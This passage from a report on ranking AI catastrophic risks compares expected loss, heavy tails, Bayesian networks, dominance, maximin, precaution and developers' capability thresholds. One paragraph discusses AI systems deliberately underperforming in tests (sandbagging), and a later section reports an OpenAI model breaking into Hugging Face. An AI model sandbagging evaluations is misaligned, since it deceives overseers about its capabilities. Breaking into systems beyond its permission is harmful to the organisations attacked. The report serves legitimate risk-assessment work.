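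Published tail indices for cyber losses are often around 0.6 to 0.7, which would put sabotage far ahead. Those figures cover all kinds of cyber incidents, so they may not apply to infrastructure. Ransomware losses could have a heavy tail too, but a small company can't lose much more than it is worth, so the average loss is easier to bound.

The tail matters much less for comparisons within one scenario. If AI doubles the chance of successful sabotage from 5% to 10%, the expected loss doubles for any α that gives a finite mean, because the average damage is the same in both cases. Defenders can therefore use such models to decide which step of an attack to block, even if nobody knows how bad the worst attack would be. This no longer works if AI also makes larger attacks possible. Lowering α from 1.1 to 0.9, with the same cap, more than doubles the average damage even if the frequency of attacks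 doesn't change.

SaferAI's models are therefore better suited to choosing defences within a scenario than to ranking scenarios against each other.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's approach, to AI. They start with the AI system itself, whereas SaferAI starts with a short list of scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes how assessors examine the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider harm from the system's incompetence as well as its competence, and trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

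This search is more likely to reveal an unfamiliar danger, but it can also produce more pathways than anyone can analyse. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming".

Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. They use broad bands instead of exact figures and combine likelihood and severity in a matrix with ten risk levels.

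Broad bands are a more honest way to present weak evidence, but they may overlap too much to rank harms. If an assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, such as 10–100%, 1–10% and 0.1–1%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. Severity adds uncertainty, and like the matrix, the method handles very large losses poorly. It is probably more useful for finding harms to investigate than for ranking them.

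### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The main advantage over simply multiplying probabilities is that an analyst can show when several safeguards might fail for the same reason.

Suppose an AI system has two safeguards, and each fails in 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of attacks. Now suppose one attacker in ten is highly skilled and defeats each safeguard 70% of the time, while the others defeat each one about 3.3% of the time. Each safeguard still fails in 10% of attacks overall, but both fail in about 5%, five times the rate under independence.

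Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates. If the first safeguard fails, the chance that the attacker is highly skilled rises from 10% to 70%, and the chance that the second safeguard fails rises from 10% to about 50%. Testing either safeguard alone would not have revealed that their failures are correlated.

SaferAI's cyber models are simple Bayesian networks in which each step depends on the previous step and on the AI's test score. In 2026, Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed a broader Bayesian network that includes attacks and also defences, which the SaferAI models mostly leave out. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their network estimates whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that would require action, such as pausing a system's release.

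More realistic causal models require many more numbers. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard causal networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. Analysts can represent these loops by adding a copy of the network for each period, but this requires still more estimates.

A network can also show a source of error that many risk models share. AI systems may do worse in tests than they could, because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues say that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other parameter, since underperformance in tests would make all the models underestimate risk at once. It could affect some models more than others, and so also change how the risks rank.

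### What the workshop left open

The 22 workshop participants generally expected the field to need several kinds of model, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests comparing or averaging the models' results, as climate scientists do. Even if estimates of total damage differ between models, the results may still all favor one safeguard over another, and that may be enough for a decision.

Agreement among models on how risks rank is good evidence only if the models don't share the same mistake. If five models all replace a heavy tail with a bounded range, they can all produce the same wrong ranking. A useful collection of models would include different assumptions about the largest losses, as well as different diagrams of how an attack unfolds.

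Another difficulty is that a model of a few scenarios leaves out all the others, so participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk. Lower bounds can't produce a ranking, because if one risk costs at least $10 million a year and another at least $5 million, the second could still be larger.

More detail won't necessarily improve a model, because with little data it can make the results depend heavily on guesses. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairwise correlations from 10 to 45. Most current models assume their parameters are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

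Analysts can check parts of a model, but they can't check the complete model against catastrophes that haven't happened. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a hacking task. The results can test an estimate of an attack's chance of success, but they provide almost no information about the damage from the worst attacks.

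### Dark speculation

All of these models require somebody to think of the harm first. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly, in a procedure they call dark speculation. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also revise their estimates for harms that have occurred. The agency combines the results, publishes them and begins another story.

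Dark speculation has a precedent in the US terrorism-insurance exercise described earlier, but it would add probability estimates and repeat the process many times. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters and working on several kinds of catastrophe in parallel. They also want the stories to explain what caused each disaster and what could have prevented it, which would help an organisation choose safeguards as well as rank risks.

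Each detail added to a story, such as a date or a street, can only make it less likely, and an exact sequence of events has a probability close to zero. The underwriters therefore have to price the whole class of similar events, and someone has to decide how broad that class is. The classes must not overlap, or the agency will count some losses twice.

#### What the model proves

The agency calculates λ × ξ, frequency times average loss, for each kind of catastrophe and adds the results for imagined and observed harms. Carpenter and colleagues compare this total with that of an analyst who doesn't speculate and notices only a share π of the imagined risk. They prove that the analyst's estimate differs from the agency's by

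(π − 1) × λ × ξ

for each imagined risk. If the agency puts an imagined risk at $100 million a year and the analyst notices 30% of it, the analyst's figure is $70 million lower. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. A further result is that speculation helps most in the early rounds, before the analyst has had time to learn about the same dangers informally.

These proofs compare the analyst's estimate with the agency's, not with the true risk. If the underwriters' $100 million should have been $10 million, the analyst's $30 million is closer to the truth, but the formula still counts it as $70 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but assume that those errors average out to zero. This is a strong assumption, because estimates of rare events often have a consistent bias. The model shows that leaving out imagined harms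 lowers the total, which is useful, but it does not show that the total is accurate.

#### Whether a finite average assumes away the problem

Carpenter and colleagues set two conditions on losses. The average loss must be finite, which excludes power laws with α of 1 or less. The loss must also have a moment-generating function, which is the average of e^(tZ), where Z is the loss, and is used to derive the mean and variance. Under the usual definition, this average must be finite for some positive t, but for a heavy-tailed loss, e^(tZ) grows so fast that the average is infinite for every positive t. Read strictly, the second condition excludes every heavy-tailed distribution, including the log-normal.

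Carpenter and colleagues probably don't intend that, because they say their framework can handle extreme losses, and a version of the function that uses only negative t exists for any loss. But their result about variation also needs a finite variance, which a power law has only if its tail index α is above 2. Most tail indices measured for past disasters are far lower.

Real losses have some upper limit, so it is reasonable to assume a finite average. In practice, though, the agency's estimate will be finite whatever the true distribution is, because underwriters put a finite price on each story and the agency can write only a limited number of stories. The total may therefore depend on how many stories the agency writes before it stops.

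Suppose losses from one kind of AI catastrophe follow a power law with α = 1, and the chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1% a year. The writers produce one story for losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, another for $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on, and the underwriters price each range correctly. Because α is 1, each story adds the same $23 million to the expected annual loss. Three stories add up to $69 million, and four to $92 million. An everyday harm with an expected annual loss of $80 million would rank above the catastrophe until the writers added the fourth story, which covers losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

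If α were 0.9, each story would add about 26% more to the total than the one before. The size of the world economy would eventually give the writers a reason to stop, but the last story would affect the total most, and the underwriters would have the least evidence for pricing it. Because the agency publishes each story's probability and loss, readers could at least check whether removing the last one changes the ranking.

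## Other rules for ranking catastrophic risks

Expected loss is hard to estimate for a catastrophe because it averages over events of every size, including sizes that nobody has seen. Other rules avoid that average by using only part of the loss distribution or by not using probabilities.

### Counting events above a threshold

An analyst can choose a loss that matters, such as $1 billion, and rank risks by exceedance frequency, the expected number of events per year that cost more than that. Risk A in the earlier examples causes one event a year with a tail index α of 1.5, and risk B causes one every ten years with α at 1.1. The smallest loss is $10 million for both, so the number of events per year that cost more than x million dollars is

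A: (10/x)^1.5

B: 0.1 × (10/x)^1.1

| Loss greater than | A, once in | B, once in | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 32 years | 126 years | A |
| $1 billion | 1,000 years | 1,600 years | A |
| $10 billion | 32,000 years | 20,000 years | B |
| $100 billion | 1 million years | 250,000 years | B |

The curves cross at about $3.2 billion, so A ranks first for any lower threshold and B for any higher one. Their ranking by Value-at-Risk reverses in the same way, as shown earlier.

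An organisation has to set the threshold according to how large a loss it can absorb, because the loss record doesn't determine it. An insurer with $1 billion of capital has reason to rank A first, while a government that can cope with any loss below $10 billion has reason to rank B first.

The rule's main advantage is that errors in α affect it less than they affect expected loss. An estimate of α from 100 B events could easily fall anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3. Over that range, the frequency of B events above $1 billion varies about sixfold, from once in 630 years to once in 4,000 years, while B's expected loss varies from infinite to $4 million a year. The ranking can still be wrong, because B overtakes A at the $1 billion threshold if B's true α is below 1. A safeguard that halves the frequency of a harm also halves its exceedance frequency, so the rule reflects the benefit even when the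 mean loss is infinite.

Expert surveys often rank risks by exceedance probability without using the term. The Delphi study's chances of catastrophe are roughly the probabilities that losses exceed $100 billion or a million deaths.

The rule ignores losses below the threshold and how far a loss exceeds it. The small-company ransomware in the earlier example costs $500 million a year, but it scores zero at a $1 billion threshold because each attack costs only $1 million. Reporting several thresholds, as in the table, is better than reporting one, but they may produce different rankings.

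### Stochastic dominance

Sometimes two risks rank in the same order at every threshold. Suppose risk C is like A except that it causes one event every ten years. Losses above any threshold are ten times as frequent from A as from C, so A stochastically dominates C, and anyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones should consider A the bigger risk. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because their curves cross.

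This is about the least controversial principle in decision theory. Tarsney (2018) writes in *Exceeding Expectations* that, as far as he knows, no widely discussed theory of how people should choose violates it. His informal argument, put in terms of losses, is that any objection to the smaller risk (C) applies at least as strongly to the larger one (A), because A is at least as likely as C to cause a loss of any given size or greater.

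Stochastic dominance can also rank some harms that expected loss cannot. If two harms have the same infinite-mean severity distribution but one is more frequent, expected loss ranks them equally, while dominance ranks the more frequent one higher. But dominance cannot rank two different distributions with the same finite mean, such as the exponential and the power law with means of $2 million in the first section.

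#### Overtaking

Chen and Wang propose a comparison that can rank infinite-mean losses even when their curves cross. They adapt it from the "overtaking criterion", which economists use to compare plans for accumulating capital. An agent prefers loss X to loss Y if

∫₀¹ [v(VaR_p(X)) − v(VaR_p(Y))] dp < 0

where VaR_p is the Value-at-Risk at confidence level p and v measures how bad a loss is. With v(x) = x, the analyst lines up the two risks percentile by percentile, subtracts one from the other, and only then takes the average. If Y costs $1 million more than X at every percentile, the average difference is $1 million, although each risk has an infinite mean. When the means are finite, as for A and B, the result is the same as ranking by expected loss.

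When two infinite-mean power laws cross, the one with the smaller α always ranks as the larger risk, however rare it is. Suppose one harm occurs every year with an α of 0.9, another occurs once in a million years with an α of 0.8, and both have a smallest loss of $10 million. The rarer harm ranks first, even though it is more frequent only for losses above about $10⁶⁷. This is another case of fanaticism. Capping both losses at any plausible size of the world economy puts the yearly harm first.

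#### Background uncertainty

Tarsney argues that dominance settles far more choices than it seems to, because decision-makers are also uncertain about everything else that affects the final outcome. In his basic example, an action has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Without that other uncertainty, neither the action nor doing nothing dominates the other.

Suppose the decision-maker cares about the total value in the world, measured in lives, and is unsure what it will be. For any total x, the action lifts the world to x if it succeeds and the world would otherwise have fallen short by up to two lives. It pushes the world below x if it fails and the world would otherwise have reached x with less than one life to spare. Success and failure are equally likely, but the first range is twice as wide as the second. Unless the background probability falls by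 more than half within those three lives, the action gives a better chance of reaching x than doing nothing. If it gives a better chance for every x, it dominates doing nothing.

The condition holds for every x if the background distribution is wide enough and its tails are at least as heavy as an exponential's. Tarsney considers a modest case in which the decision-maker is 95% sure that the background total lies within 500 lives of its central value. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing one death and saves two lives with probability p. It has a positive expected value when p is above 25% and dominates doing nothing when p is above about 25.2%, so the two rules nearly agree. If success would save 2,000 lives, the thresholds are 0.025% and 0.30%. For this long shot, dominance therefore requires a probability 12 times as high as expected value does.

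Tarsney sees this as a principled line between ordinary gambles and fanatical ones, but where the line falls depends on how wide the background uncertainty is. The regulator in the earlier example compares a harm that will certainly kill 1,000 people with a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁶ future lives. If the background spread is about a billion lives, dominance requires putting extinction first only when its probability is above roughly one in a million, so the regulator could start with either. If the spread is 10¹⁶ lives, dominance requires putting extinction first. Tarsney treats a billion as a conservative lower limit and thinks the true spread should be much larger.

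Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove a more general result in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. For any two gambles with different finite means, some independent background risk makes the one with the higher mean dominant. When the stakes are small, this background risk need not be enormous. A coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10 can dominate refusing the bet for someone whose other finances have a standard deviation of about $3,500.

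The theorem covers A and B, so A's larger expected loss can make it dominant despite B's heavier tail. But the background would need a tail heavy enough to outweigh B's extreme losses. Its tail index would have to be about 0.1 or less, far below any measured for real hazards. If no year's loss could exceed $10 trillion, an exponential background spread over several trillion dollars would be enough. A large national government might face that much uncertainty about its other losses, but a company would not.

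Where the argument works, it gives organisations a reason to rank risks by expected loss, but it doesn't make expected loss easier to estimate.

When neither option dominates, Tarsney holds that choosing either is rational. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave such options unranked and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. That backup role seems right for ranking risks. An analyst can use dominance to rank pairs where one risk dominates the other, but needs another rule for the rest.

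### Rules that need no probabilities

A decision-maker who trusts none of the available probabilities can look only at the outcomes. Suppose a regulator has three options for a new AI system, with these invented net benefits in billions of dollars:

| Option | System is safe | System is flawed | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | 60 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
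| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The maximin rule selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, which is the ban. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the system is safe, a ban gives up $100 billion and restriction gives up $40 billion. If the system is flawed, restriction costs $50 billion more than a ban. Restriction is therefore selected, because its largest regret, $50 billion, is the smallest of the three. A regulator who maximised expected value would release the system if the chance of a flaw were below 4%, restrict it between 4% and 55%, and ban it above that.

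#### When maximin makes sense

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers maximin for AI and other technologies when regulators can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule suitable when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives.

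Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, uses these conditions to defend precaution. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would sensibly choose the second, since the extra $50 is hardly worth the danger. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that nobody bases the choice on an imaginary disaster.

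Rawls's second condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because people who expect the technology to cure diseases or greatly raise incomes care a lot about those gains. The conditions therefore don't support a ban on advanced AI in general, but they fit narrower choices better. For example, refusing to give anonymous users detailed help with dangerous pathogens gives up fairly little and removes one route to a very bad outcome.

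In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) concludes that the maximin rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but that it is attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend eliminating them anyway.

Another weakness of maximin is that it ranks risks only by their largest possible losses. Human extinction could be the worst case for misaligned AI, engineered pathogens and several other dangers, so they would all tie for first even if one were a thousand times as likely as another.

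#### Regret and equal probabilities

Minimax regret accounts for lost benefits, but adding an option that is then rejected can change which of the others it selects. Suppose the regulator could also ban the system and fund a rival design, which would lose $50 billion if the original were safe and gain $80 billion if it were flawed. If the system is flawed, the best result is now a gain of $80 billion, so the greatest regret from restriction rises to $130 billion. The greatest regret is still $100 billion for a simple ban, and it is $150 billion for the rival design. The regulator therefore rejects the rival design but switches from restriction to a simple ban.

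An analyst without evidence can also treat every possibility as equally likely. With a 50% chance of a flaw, restriction has an expected benefit of $5 billion in the table, the highest of the three options. If the analyst divides "flawed" into two kinds of flaw and gives all three possibilities the same probability, restriction has an expected loss of $13 billion and the ban is best. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, and in this example the best option depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities.

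#### Breakeven analysis

Regulators often know something about the range of outcomes. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. He notes that this breakeven analysis stops working when both costs and benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion.

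The same method can help when the probability is unknown. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if that chance is above one in 5,000 without the safeguard. The regulator needs to judge only whether the chance is above that figure, and experts may agree on this even if they disagree about the exact probability.

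### Precaution against ruin

Maximin puts a bad year and the end of a civilisation on the same scale. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, instead put irreversible, system-wide harm in a separate class, which they call ruin. They would forbid any action that might severely harm public health or the environment as a whole unless its supporters prove that it is almost certainly safe.

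Small risks of ruin accumulate. If each new technology has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation, the chance that at least one will is 9.5% after 100 technologies, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. An insurer can make up for a bad year with later good ones, but a civilisation that has ended has no later years in which to recover.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the danger keeps recurring. If each technology were half as dangerous as the one before, starting from one in 1,000, the total chance of ruin would never exceed about 0.2%. One of the main disputes is whether the danger from AI would persist or fall as people learn to control it.

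The principle sorts harms into two groups but doesn't rank the harms within either, much as a capability threshold does for AI models. A harm's group doesn't depend on its tail index. Nuclear accident costs have one of the heaviest tails on record, yet Taleb and colleagues consider nuclear harm comparatively limited and well understood. They put genetically modified organisms in the ruin group, although Weitzman was less worried about modified crops. The principle therefore relies on a judgement about which harms could spread without limit.

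The required proof may also be impossible, since a few uneventful decades reveal almost nothing about very small risks.

#### When precaution forbids every option

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists inability to guide decisions first among the main objections to such principles. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, raises this objection against strong versions, which require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He argues that these versions forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk.

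The ban looked safe in the regulator's table because the table left out harms that the AI system might prevent. A third possibility is a pandemic that the system could help stop. Suppose the net loss would then be $100 billion with full release, $300 billion with restriction and $1,200 billion with a ban. The ban now has the worst possible outcome of the three options, so maximin ranks it last instead of first. A regulator taking precautions against both dangers would have to reject release because the system might be flawed and reject the ban because of the pandemic, while restriction would still leave some of each danger.

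Limiting the principle to ruin answers part of the objection. If only one option could end civilisation, the principle rules it out. But some people think AI could cause such a disaster, and others think it could prevent one. If both claims are credible, the regulator has to compare their probabilities, which the principle was supposed to avoid.

### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, analysts keep their competing models instead of choosing one, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most or all. They test each policy in every model and record the conditions under which it performs badly. They then ask how plausible those conditions are, and whether changing the policy would help.

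The earlier table of expected losses for A and B can serve as a small example. It combines four possible values of α for B, from 1.1 down to 0.8, with four caps, from $100 billion to $100 trillion, giving 16 models. Suppose an organisation can afford to halve A's frequency, halve B's, or cut both by a quarter.

| Policy | Lowest saving per year | Highest saving per year | Lowest share of the best policy's saving |
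|---|---|---|---|
| Halve A | $15 million | $15 million | 31% |
| Halve B | $3 million | $48 million | 22% |
| Cut both by a quarter | $9 million | $32 million | 61% |

Splitting the effort is not the best policy in any of the 16 models, but it always achieves at least 61% of what the best policy would. An organisation that wanted to avoid a large mistake might choose it without deciding whether A or B is the bigger risk. An organisation that only wanted to be sure of saving $10 million a year would halve A instead.

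The analysis also shows that more evidence about the cap would help. Halving A does worst when B's α is 0.8 and the cap is $100 trillion. If engineers could show that no B event could cost more than $1 trillion, halving A would achieve at least 83% of the best saving in every remaining model.

However, a policy's robustness depends on which models are included. Counting the models under which a policy passes treats them as equally likely, and an analyst can change the count by adding more models of one kind. Leaving out the models with the heaviest tails would make halving A look safe. The method suits deep uncertainty better than a single estimate, but someone still has to decide which models are plausible and how much failure is tolerable.

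### Catastrophes that depend on one another

All of these rules compare risks or policies as if society could decide about each separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this assumption can fail when the catastrophes, or the costs of preventing them, are large compared with the economy.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. People have constant relative risk aversion with η = 2, as in the climate examples. If there were only one catastrophe, society would give up at most 33% of its present and future consumption to prevent it. If society faced both and could prevent only one, it would give up as much as 40%, because the other catastrophe will make people poorer and each unit of consumption saved will matter more to them. To prevent both, it would give up at most 60%, less than the 80%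 obtained by adding 40% for each.

Now suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. Martin and Pindyck calculate total welfare as −5 if society prevents neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both. The best choice is to prevent only one, because paying for the first leaves society too poor for the second to be worthwhile.

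For a longer list, let wᵢ be the share of consumption that society would give up to prevent catastrophe i alone, with the others still possible, and τᵢ the share that prevention costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into changes in utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

When η is above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + sum of the Bᵢ) / (product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

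Because the benefits add while the costs multiply, each extra project needs a higher benefit-cost ratio to be worthwhile. Once society has decided to prevent the first catastrophe, the second is worth preventing only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can therefore lead to the wrong set. Take three invented catastrophes and keep η at 2. Society would pay 75% of consumption to prevent X, which costs 60%, and 40% each to prevent Y and Z, which cost 10% each. The formula then gives the net benefit as a multiple of present consumption:

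| Catastrophes prevented | Equivalent to multiplying consumption by |
|---|---|
| X | 1.60 |
| Y | 1.50 |
| X and Y | 1.68 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.73 |
| Y and Z | 1.89 |

If society could prevent only one of the three, it should choose X. A government that started with X and kept adding worthwhile projects would end up preventing all three, although preventing only Y and Z would be better.

Ranking by the ratio of benefit to cost can fail too. Suppose society would pay 75% to prevent one catastrophe at a cost of 50%, and 25% to prevent another at a cost of 9%. The second has the better ratio, but the best choice is to prevent only the first.

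These examples use huge costs. Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary cost-benefit rule works for a few small projects, but it can fail for many small ones. If preventing each of many catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only about 17 of them when η is 2, and about 6 when η is 4. Finding the best set means checking every combination. This is feasible for the 24 risks in the Delphi study, which have about 17 million combinations, so the main obstacle is estimating the benefits and costs.

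Unlike extinction, the catastrophes in this model make people poorer but leave them alive to face the next one. If two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing one danger raises that chance by 9 percentage points, and then removing the other raises it by 10, so preventing one makes preventing the other slightly more valuable.

Catastrophes can also share causes. Martin and Pindyck note that work against nuclear terrorism might help prevent bioterrorism. Such a policy, or one that slowed the race between AI developers, would rank too low if an analyst counted only one of its benefits.

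### Ranking actions instead of risks

A list of risks in order of size doesn't tell an organisation what to do first. To choose between actions, it needs the harm averted per dollar:

expected loss × share of the loss removed / cost of the action

Suppose a $10 million programme would cut A's expected loss of $30 million a year by 10%, while a $1 million programme would halve B's expected loss of $11 million a year. The first averts $0.30 of harm per dollar and the second $5.50, so B's programme should come first, even though A's expected loss is nearly three times as large.

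Choosing actions in order of harm averted per dollar works well when the actions are small and independent, but it can go wrong when they are large. Suppose an organisation with $10 million is considering three actions. One costs $6 million and averts $18 million of harm, and the other two cost $5 million each and avert $14 million and $13 million. The first has the best ratio, but after buying it the organisation can't afford either of the others. Buying the other two instead averts $27 million.

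The formula still contains expected loss, so heavy tails remain a problem when it is used to compare actions against different risks. As with SaferAI's models, the tail matters much less when two actions reduce the frequency of the same risk.

The tail matters again when choosing between an action that makes events rarer and one that limits how bad they can get. For example, an AI developer might choose between better screening of users and a reliable way to shut down every copy of a system once something goes wrong. The table shows how much of the uncapped expected loss each kind of safeguard would remove.

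| Safeguard | A, α = 1.5 | B, α = 1.1 | B, α = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the frequency | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Limit every event to $10 billion | 2% | 46% | 79% |
| Limit every event to $1 billion | 7% | 57% | 85% |

Limiting the largest events achieves little for A. For B, a $10 billion limit is worth almost as much as halving the frequency if α is 1.1, and considerably more if α is 1.03. An organisation that ranked the same safeguards by how much they reduce the frequency of losses above $1 billion would assign no value to the $10 billion limit.

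## How developers, regulators and insurers set priorities

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can estimate its expected loss. Many of the largest developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger predetermined safeguards. Regulators of dangerous industries set limits on how often accidents of a given size may happen. Insurers price some losses and refuse to cover others.

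### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a severe harm, defined as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It then identifies a capability that could lead to that harm. For biological weapons, a model has "High" capability if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

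OpenAI tests new models for these abilities. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which could create a new kind of threat, also needs them during development. OpenAI has committed to halting development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Expected loss depends on what a model can do, how many people would use it to cause harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. A capability threshold is based only on the first. This is an advantage when a harm has no historical record, because nobody has to estimate a frequency or a tail index α before acting on the threshold.

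However, thresholds can't rank the abilities that cross them. Suppose one model's biological abilities add a 0.1% annual chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people on average, and its cyber abilities add a 2% annual chance of one that kills 1,000. The expected tolls are 100 and 20 deaths a year, but both abilities could be rated High.

OpenAI sets priorities when it chooses which abilities to track. It tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not achievable in the same way with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Abilities that fail any of these criteria can become "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. These categories include help with nuclear weapons and the ability to work for long periods without human direction. A danger that nobody knows how to measure therefore gets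 no threshold, however large its expected loss.

#### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AFP reported on 3 September that the company had begun to release it.

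The threshold describes an ability, so OpenAI could make this decision without estimating how many attackers would use Astra or how much damage they would do. It also strengthened its safeguards while the evidence was still preliminary, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Acting this early is sensible when a danger might be severe, but it would be hard to justify from a record of past losses.

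In November the company gave the same rating to a second model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6 Cyber is built to find and exploit security flaws, and only a small group of vetted customers could use it at first. The rating doesn't reflect who has access to a model or which safeguards are switched on, although the expected harm depends on both.

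It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and so don't commit the company to much. Still, a promise to "sufficiently minimise" a risk requires some view of how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody puts a number on it.

OpenAI has since added more checks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, after Astra's test results and after another OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that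 a system's risk is acceptable. Each review determines whether a model may go ahead but doesn't rank its dangers by importance.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic matched levels of capability with required safeguards and promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version dropped the promise to pause.

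Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as effective from 8 July, is organised around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with a procedure for outside review. Anthropic had already committed to reporting on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Reports can cover how likely a harm is as well as whether a model has crossed a threshold, so this approach leaves more room for comparing risks, but it also relies more on the report writers' judgement.

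Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", which it describes only as bringing a heightened risk of severe harm, without defining "severe harm". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that Google DeepMind was the only developer to cover all four areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Most of its areas have a single level, whereas OpenAI uses two. Google DeepMind links each level to a published scale of protection against model theft and explains why. It sets no criteria for how much risk from misaligned AI it would accept.

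### What the frameworks leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% on one it barely acknowledges, and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

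The scores for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, were especially low:

| Developer | Setting a risk tolerance | Stating it as probability times severity |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 10% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% |
| Magic | under 10% | 10% |

None of the 12 companies stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. xAI came close to stating a severity, with a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gave no acceptable probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also lacks one. Two companies could therefore publish the same definition even if one would accept a one-in-a-million chance of that harm and the other a one-in-ten chance.

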